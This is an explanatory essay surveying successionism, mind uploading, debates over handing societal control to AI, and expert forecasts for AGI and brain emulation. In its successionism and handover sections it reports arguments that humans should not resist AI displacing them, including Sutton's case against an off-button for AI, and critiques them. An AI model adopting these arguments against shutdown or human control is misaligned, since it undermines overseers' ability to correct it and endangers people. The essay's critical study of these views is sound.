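If uploads weren't the same people as the originals, their own reports wouldn't reveal it, just as they wouldn't reveal a loss of consciousness. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading once their friends and relatives have gone through it and seem unchanged, and they might accept destructive scanning for the same reason. Society could also treat uploads as the same people for purposes such as marriage and property, though this wouldn't bring the originals back if they had died. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher,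 2017) examines this social side of identity.

People might still want to leave an upload behind, as they want to leave children or books. But they would have no reason to shorten their own lives for it. They could live as long as medicine allowed and have their brains scanned after they died.

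## Whether people should be carried over or replaced by AI

The fifth premise of the Singulatarian position is that the outcome would be desirable. People who accept this premise disagree about whether existing people should be part of that outcome. Supporters of the transfer view want existing people to continue on artificial hardware, while successionists would leave the future to AI systems and think it could be very good without any human minds.

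Several of the best-known writers have held both views, sometimes in the same book. The views differ on whether to accept a hypothetical offer to build a civilisation of wise and happy machines, on condition that every living person dies and leaves no children or uploads. Anyone who holds the transfer view has to refuse, while a consistent successionist should accept if the machines are good enough.

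### The hope of being carried over

Nick Bostrom made the philosophical case for becoming posthuman in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", an essay from 2006. By "posthuman" he means someone with at least one general capacity, such as health or intellect, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the passage where he asks readers to imagine turning 170, feeling stronger than ever and having invented new forms of art. Bostrom starts from wishes most people already have, such as keeping their memory or their ear for music. Someone who wants to keep those abilities has some reason to want more of them. This supports modest improvements better than enormous ones, because a mind changed beyond recognition may no longer belong to the person who wanted the improvement. Bostrom's argument is about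 what would be good for people who already exist, and nothing in it favours replacing them.

For Kurzweil the choice hardly arises, since he expects humans and machines to merge.

The early Singulatarian version of the transfer view was less secure. In his *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that one reason to hurry towards endless growth for everyone was that all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted to keep them. But he also considered superintelligences that had no use for humans and broke them up for their atoms, and he wrote that the machines might be right. He supposed that if we were clever enough to follow their reasons, we would agree and kill ourselves. He refused to hope for any paradise that went against "the ultimate good". Anyone who reasons this way would have to give up the transfer view if a greater mind ruled against it. Yudkowsky later stopped assuming that greater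 minds would be good.

### The hope of being succeeded

In *Mind Children*, the book that describes the robot surgeon, Moravec also looks forward to machines taking over. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and his name for our heirs, "the children of our minds". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, titled a 1994 article "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children". He expected people to replace their own bodies and brains part by part, so some of these children would be us. Both writers use "children" for uploaded people as well as for machines that were never human.

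Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, distinguished three groups in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction, "Terrans" want to stop them, and "Cyborgists" hope to become such machines themselves. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, although he expected the dispute to end in a war that killed billions.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the most eminent living successionist. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began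 his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Price coined the phrase "cheerful apocalyptics" for people with this attitude, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, and not humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He also asks that it be conscious and that it keep evolving and opening up new kinds of experience. He described this to a WIRED reporter covering a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025, and the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the start of the report. Faggella also interviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, and the episode's title suggests that Carlsmith's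 candidate is a whole civilisation rather than a single machine.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible, sets no such requirement. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably just wanted technology to advance faster.

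### The argument in steps

These writers give different reasons, but most of them would accept something like this:

1. A being matters morally because of its mind, whatever its species.
2. AI minds could have more of what makes minds matter. They could live longer, feel more, and exist in far greater numbers.
3. A future of AI minds could therefore be better than any human future.
4. We should bring about the better future, even if humans lose control of it or die out.
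5. Anyone who still prefers humans is biased towards their own kind.

Vox recounts that in 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism," a bias toward his own species, because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over.

The first step is the easiest to accept, since if a machine really suffered, it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain just because it was made of chips. Estrada's *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* uses "human supremacy" for the widely held view that ethics and public policy ought to privilege human interests. In a world with conscious machines, some forms of that view would be ugly. But equal concern for other minds doesn't oblige people to let those minds replace them. Your neighbours' happiness counts as much as yours, but you wouldn't wrong or insult a happier family by refusing to die so that they could have your house.

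The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a stronger position in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would go better without us. If a human agreed with them, Williams thought the right question to ask that person was "Which side are you on?" People have asked the same question in defence of their race, which makes his answer uncomfortable. The comparison is limited, though, because racists mistreat people who exist, whereas successors that humans decline to build aren't there to be wronged. If conscious AIs already existed and humans kept them as slaves, the charge of bias would be much harder to answer.

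Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, disputes the third step. She argues that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point. Value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". That is a good reason for people to want to go on living, but it doesn't show that the AI future would be worse, because billions of conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too.

### Whether the successor has to feel anything

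The second step is the least certain, because nobody knows whether a computer can have experiences. If it can't, a world of brilliant machines might have nobody in it to enjoy the marvels they made, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Some successionists might favour replacing humanity even if the machines were unlikely to be conscious. Suppose a future of conscious machines would be worth 1,000 times as much as a human one, a future of unconscious machines would be worth nothing, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the machines are conscious. The expected value of the machine future is then ten times that of the human one. Someone who decides by expected value should replace humanity, despite a 99 per cent chance that this would end everything of value. Most people will see this as a reason to distrust that way of deciding.

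Even a person who trusts them has no reason to rush. If the good future would last a billion years, spending a thousand years to find out whether machines feel anything would use up one millionth of it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that when so much time is at stake, avoiding a permanent mistake matters vastly more than starting early. A successionist in a hurry needs another reason, such as a belief that humans will soon destroy themselves.

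Others don't require experience at all. At Faggella's second symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived. The researcher argued that the human spirit would live on in a sense, because companies had trained the AIs on human text. But a library on the Moon would also preserve the human spirit in that sense. Verdon's appeal to the universe's direction has a different fault. The universe also tends towards disorder, and few people think we ought to increase disorder.

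### Why a better future needn't cost us this one

Even if the first three steps are right and AI minds would make the future much better, it doesn't follow that humans should be replaced. The Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine civilisation that used all the rest could leave the Earth alone, with people still living on it, and achieve nearly everything the successionist hopes for.

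The argument therefore supports, at most, creating AI minds. Supporting human extinction requires the further premise that humans and AI minds can't live side by side.

The fourth step also takes a side in an old dispute about future people. Some philosophers count every happy life equally, including lives that have yet to be created. Others think we owe something to people who exist or will exist, and nothing to those we could have created but didn't. On the second view, letting AI replace humans would deprive everyone now alive of their future, while no one would be deprived if AI minds were never created.

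### Whose consent

Parents don't ask their neighbours before having a child, so if AIs are our children, perhaps their makers needn't ask other people before creating them. But parents don't expect a child to displace their neighbours, and they have years to raise it among adults who are stronger than it is.

Most people haven't agreed to be replaced. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) puts the number of people who don't want digital beings to take over at about 8.3 billion, the entire world population. Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of the movement's harshest critics, is exaggerating, but Faggella seems to agree that most people don't want this. At the New York symposium, he told Brad Carson, a former congressman who wanted AI to stay a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

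Opinion polls on AI mostly cover safety and regulation, and rarely replacement. In a 2025 survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. People who don't want an uncontrollable machine presumably don't want to be replaced by one, but a better question would be whether they would accept a safe and benevolent successor.

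The evidence about AI researchers' views is only anecdotal. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and some who consider it unethical to have human babies. Samuel saw staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York symposium, though people could attend without agreeing, as Carson did. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) had overheard similar remarks after three weeks in San Francisco but thought the opinion uncommon.

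Replacing people with AI seems to require far wider agreement than a new product does, and more than a few laboratories can supply, because people who had given way to a successor could not vote to come back, whereas a country that regrets its nuclear power stations can close them. Unanimous consent would be too much to ask, since nobody obtained it for cars or nuclear power.

The transfer view is much stronger here, because each person can decide whether to be uploaded. It is weaker if people who aren't uploaded can't earn a living or defend themselves. A biologist at the New York symposium readily said that only a select group would survive the merger with AI.

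### Tools, neighbours and Torres's objection

The simplest alternative is Carson's position that AI should remain "a tool for us". *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* makes a literary case for staying as we are. It names four possible futures after Nietzsche, Turing, the Jesuit philosopher Teilhard de Chardin and Shakespeare, and finds all but Shakespeare's obviously horrible. Nietzsche's future is one of genetically edited supermen. Shakespeare's is presumably one in which people could still recognise themselves in his plays.

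The tool view keeps decisions with people, but it assumes that the tools have no interests of their own. If they turned out to be conscious, they would be closer to servants than to tools. Samuel also objects that humans have always changed. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, for example, so "stay as we are" doesn't specify which changes to allow.

Some humanists would prefer coexistence. In an interview reposted as *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), one says that nothing in their humanism rules out a future in which humans "share the planet with many more kinds of minds".

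In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes two ways posthumans could arise. They could be extensions of us, through uploading, merger or radical enhancement, or they could be separate AIs that displace us like an invasive species on an island. Torres complains that journalists condemn displacement but overlook extension, which has more supporters in Silicon Valley. Torres believes extension would end the same way.

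Torres then divides the programme into two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, and replacing humanity with it. People who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres argues that the first step would lead to the second, because once posthumans ran the world, they would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be economically and politically useless but would still use land and energy that posthumans could put to better use.

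Humans would need only a tiny share of the Sun's energy, but that alone doesn't give posthumans a reason to leave it to them. Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 by imagining someone asking Bernard Arnault, who was then worth about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, and he wouldn't hand it over just because he could afford to. Rich people do, however, give far larger sums to things they care about, and people keep nature reserves and elderly dogs without needing them to be useful. Coexistence therefore depends on whether the posthumans care about humans, and has little to do with whether humans are useful to them.

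Humans have driven a great many species to extinction without disliking them, which is the best evidence for Torres's case against coexistence. Extensions of us, such as uploads, might be kinder to biological humans than separate AIs would be, since an upload could have a sister who remained biological. That tie would weaken after a few generations of uploads. Torres has shown that coexistence would be precarious and would need strong protection, but calling it "totally implausible" goes too far.

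Torres counts Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among the "pro-extinctionists". Altman says that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with Nectome to have his brain preserved. Amodei, in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", wrote that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" but also carry risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out. Torres bases the label on a prediction about where such technology would lead, but someone can support a policy with terrible consequences without wanting them.

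Few of those criticised have answered Torres directly, but their statements suggest what they would say. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes. He wants to transform the body rather than leave it, and said of uploading, "I’d rather have my body". Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such movements, objects to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism. The two positions do appear to differ, since transhumanists want more for humans while antihumanists want there to be fewer humans.

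### The quarrel over handing power to AI

Most of the public dispute in 2026 concerned a milder proposal called handover, in which humans live on but machines run things. The positions differ in two respects:

| View | What happens to biological humans | Who decides the future |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | They live on | People |
| Coexistence | They live beside other kinds of minds | People, perhaps with others |
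| Transfer view | They may move to artificial hardware | Uploaded or enhanced people, perhaps with AI |
| Handover | They live on in comfort | AI |
| Successionism | They may die out | AI |

An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he didn't prefer a handover to AI, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. Others want a handover. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity if we were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably shared our values. Alexander says that people who would ban such machines permanently would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and what democracy would mean after a handover.

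On 5 October, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine that March, traces how his use of the image had changed. In 2014 he hoped we were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". By 2025 it increasingly appeared to him that we were, and in the October post he treated this as a kind of success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took him to be ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, though Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people, and as Davis notes, a computer doesn't necessarily delete a bootloader after it has done its job.

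Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, read Musk's post in the same way. In a lecture at Harvard that October, he explained why such ideas meet so little resistance. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society, and said people share it because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. Sutton's advice not to resist relies on the same sense of inevitability, but people can have good reason to delay even an inevitable outcome, as they do when they see a doctor to postpone death.

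A week later the argument reached the heads of the companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also noted that Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that in 2024 he had described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. She added that he had spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

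Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

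His distinction fits some of those remarks better than others. Handing over the steering wheel delegates only a task, but deciding who gets paid, and for what, is a large part of governing. He had, however, offered that economy only as a possibility and said that the AIs' judgements could derive from human values.

His rivals sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. He also accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him on that, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human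 free will'* (Constantin, 2026). These executives all say that people should govern, but they also all sell systems that take over more and more of the work through which people govern.

One limit Amodei said he might accept is on the feedback loop in which AI builds each new generation of AI. With too little supervision, he wrote, AI's abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a similar loss of control even without a takeover. Within twenty years, he says, people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. Parliaments could still vote in such a world, but on questions that only the machines understood, without anyone having decided to hand over power.

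## How the position compares with expert forecasts

Singulatarians have been unusually willing to predict dates. Their dates for AI are early but no longer out of the ordinary. Their best-known date for uploading, however, is more than eighty years earlier than the one neuroscientists give.

### The dates Singulatarians gave

Good's deadline of 2000 passed long ago, but Vinge's has not. In 1993 Vinge gave specific years, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge's prediction covers only intelligence, and he gave no year by which anybody would be living in a computer.

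The archived encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* contrasts Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, with Vinge's. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, that uploading would succeed by the end of the 2030s, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept both 2029 and 2045.

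The timescale Aaronson attributed to Singulatarians in general is much later, at "perhaps 50-200 years," or 2063 to 2213 if counted from 2013. He remarked that the projected timescales vary, and they vary widely, since the earliest year in his range is eighteen years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

### What has to happen before AI counts as human-level

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a 2012–2013 poll of four groups about when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median (middle) answer for a 50% chance was 2040 overall, 2040 among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. Expert surveys usually report medians because a few extreme answers can distort an average. In this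 poll, the averages were decades later than the medians because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. In October 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" more demandingly than the earlier survey had, as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The median researcher gave this an even chance by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. In a survey of 738 researchers a year earlier, the median date was 2060.

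AI Impacts asked other participants a different question, about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2116.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The researchers put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the gap suggests that many hadn't thought through what "every task" includes. It is easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than replacing a surgeon, and those who answered about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had named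 a job that might be among the last to be automated.

Forecasts depend on the form of the question as well as the event, so a date like 2047 is not precise to the year. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which something has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

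The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most experts on the panel expect AGI before 2100, with a median of 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that year's run of mathematical results. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time needed to convince them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the definition as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

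Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich listed nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last was "AGI 2027", which he did not define, and Lee asks how anyone will score it. Benaich does score his own predictions, and he judged that two of the previous year's ten came true, five came partly true and three failed.

Some forecasters predict a narrower event instead of "AGI". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers until it reaches that level. The forecast therefore depends on how large a speed-up would make the programmers dispensable, which is partly a guess.

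| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2012–13 | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could replace people in any occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than half of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
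| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | 2028 |

Expert forecasts vary so widely that one can be found to support almost any date, including 2030. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 per cent in the spring of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. This forecast is narrower than Kurzweil's for 2029, because it counts work of minimally sufficient quality as success and excludes manual tasks.

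Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, although AI Impacts found that most groups it invited responded at similar rates.

Most of these dates also assume that nobody stops AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. If that happened, human-level AI could arrive decades after 2047 without proving the 2023 forecast wrong.

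### Forecasts that leave out the substrate

All these dates concern what machines will be able to do, so a forecaster could answer every question without an opinion on whether a mind can be transferred from a brain to an artificial substrate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers effects of AI such as changes in the value of technology companies, their hiring and the building of very large data centres. The institute has also asked its panel to compare AI with earlier inventions. Among the experts, 53 per cent now think AI will most likely rank as a "technology of the century", up from 38 per cent in the panel's first survey. That level puts AI alongside electricity, whereas Aaronson's Singulatarians compare the singularity with the first appearance of life.

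One of the panel's forecasts bears on whether the future will be worth wanting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect AI to bring large gains in health and wealth. But they expect average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. No group's median went above 6.1, even for a future of rapid AI progress. Many forecasters pointed out that a financial crisis and a pandemic had hardly moved the figure. A Singulatarian could reply that neither event changed human nature, as uploading would, and that the panel wasn't forecasting a world of uploads. Still, people who expect AI to transform the economy don't generally expect it to make people much more satisfied with their lives.

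When experts agree with a Singulatarian about the date of human-level AI, that agreement covers only the first of the position's five premises, or part of it. Expert opinion on the other four would have to come from neuroscientists, people who study machine consciousness, and philosophers.

### When neuroscientists expect a brain emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. It asked by which year someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human, and defined emulation much as Zanichelli and colleagues do.

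| Species | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist expects an even chance that someone will have emulated a worm by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The median date for emulating a human brain, 2125, is approximate. Participants had to pick from a list on which the neighbouring options were 2095 and 2150, so 2125 could stand for anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s. But even the year by which they saw a 10 per cent chance of human brain emulation is about thirty-five years later than Kurzweil's date for uploading.

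Aaronson's range of 2063 to 2213 fits these answers better than any other Singulatarian date, since 2125 falls well inside it. The range now looks late as a forecast of superhuman AI.

The neuroscientists were more optimistic that emulation is possible in principle than their forecast dates suggest. They gave a median probability of 40 per cent that an emulation of a perfectly preserved animal brain could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memories if the only recordings available came from other members of its species. The median rose to 62 per cent if there were recordings from the same animal. The lower figure is more relevant to customers of brain preservation, who usually die without leaving detailed recordings, but it still assumes perfect preservation.

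Neuroscientists agree less when the question is more specific. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories are mainly stored in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that a complete static map of a brain, down to its individual biomolecules, would in principle be enough to read out even one memory, such as a route through a maze, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. Nearly half thought that reading out a memory might also require measurements of changing activity. Only 5.2 per cent thought that quantum-level properties might be necessary, which supports Aaronson's concession that the brain stores memories in an ordinary way.

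The neuroscientists' answers about decoding memories from a preserved brain clustered near 10 per cent and near 75 per cent, so few were close to the median of 41 per cent. Specialists in the physical basis of memory gave a lower median than other neuroscientists, 30 per cent against 50, but there were few specialists and the difference could be due to chance.

Only 12.1 per cent of the invited memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the other invited neuroscientists replied, although the researchers offered them $75 and $20 respectively. Those who find brain emulation absurd may well have ignored the invitation. If so, the profession as a whole would give later dates than the respondents did.

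A Singulatarian can reply that AI will bring the neuroscientists' date forward, which is a better argument than objecting to the sample. AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, and neuroscientists' median forecast for a human emulation is 2125. If both are right, machines better than any living neuroscientist would take 78 years to finish the work. That is possible if microscopes and tissue limit progress. But Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues didn't tell the neuroscientists to assume superhuman help, and it seems more likely that most of them were imagining research done by people like themselves. If so, the 2125 date is a forecast for neuroscience without superhuman AI. To test that, a survey would have to ask how long emulation would take *after* machines surpass people.

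### Digital minds before copied minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey asked about any computer system that has experiences and at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, whether it was copied from a brain or built from scratch.

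The median participant gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that someone will create one. The median estimates were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The estimates rise more slowly in later years partly because many participants allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds altogether, a risk that accumulates with time.

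Brain simulations did best when Caviola and Saad asked which systems could have experiences in principle, and badly when they asked which would be the first to have them:

| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation, human or animal | 88 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Machine learning, as in today's chatbots | 70 per cent | 50 per cent |
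| Other, such as brain-like chips | 85 per cent | 10 per cent |
| No digital mind is ever created | | 20 per cent |

Participants explained the reversal mostly by saying that companies are already building machine-learning systems on an enormous scale, that past attempts to simulate brains have disappointed, and that investors now prefer commercially viable AI. Several thought whole brain emulation was far off, or would come only after AGI, perhaps with its help. According to the responses, one route to emulation before AGI would require a coordinated moratorium on building AGI with machine learning.

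This reverses an order that used to seem natural. Chalmers argued in 2010 that emulating a brain was one way to create AI. One participant recalled that before large language models, people had expected digital minds to come before AGI. The participant wondered whether the change of mind was justified, and suggested that we may keep deciding that consciousness requires more than whatever machines have just achieved.

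If conscious AI comes before uploading, there may be billions of digital minds before the first human is uploaded. The future successionists want would then arrive well before the one wanted by people who hope to be uploaded. Caviola and Saad asked participants to suppose that a machine-learning system became the first digital mind by 2040. The median guess was that within five years, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

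Caviola and Saad recruited their small sample partly through groups that study digital minds, and warn that it probably includes too many people who find such minds plausible or important. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 per cent among both AI experts and digital-minds researchers, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the seven professional forecasters. A larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola and Saad cite, nevertheless gave the same year, 2050, for an even chance of AI with subjective experience. Members of the American public also gave 2050, though they presumably know less about the subject, so the agreement may just reflect a preference for round numbers.

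### What philosophers say about surviving

A 2020 survey of philosophers addressed whether an uploaded person would still be the same person, which surveys of dates cannot settle. David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, though not everyone answered every question. About 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives, and about 54 per cent towards the view that the person dies.

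They were more open to machine consciousness. About 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, although only about 3 per cent thought this of the AI systems of 2020. Caviola and Saad note that 36 per cent of philosophers of mind favoured functionalism about consciousness, which made it the most popular view.

The uploading vote is the worst result for the transfer view in any of these surveys. It isn't evidence in the way a neuroscientist's estimate might be, because philosophers have no instrument for detecting survival and their answers depend on arguments that anyone can examine. But a Singulatarian can't cite expert opinion for the fourth premise, because a majority of the relevant experts think that a person who is uploaded dies.

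### How earlier predictions turned out

The first predictions of superhuman AI, such as Good's, came too soon. Since about 2024, however, the usual mistake has gone the other way.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and someone who read their "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have been fairly accurate. In March 2025, Todd had argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He now thinks his numbers were too low.

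The clearest example is a question about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert put the probability at 60 per cent. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent or more, and a quarter at 30 per cent or less. The proof came in November 2026, more than thirteen years before the deadline.

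Forecasters often score such answers by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. Someone who said 81 per cent scores 0.04, the median expert 0.16, and someone who said 30 per cent 0.49. A single question can't rank people reliably, but believers in fast progress did say that this kind of result would come early.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted progress in 2025 about equally well. People can agree about the next year and still disagree about the decades after it, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle who is right about 2045.

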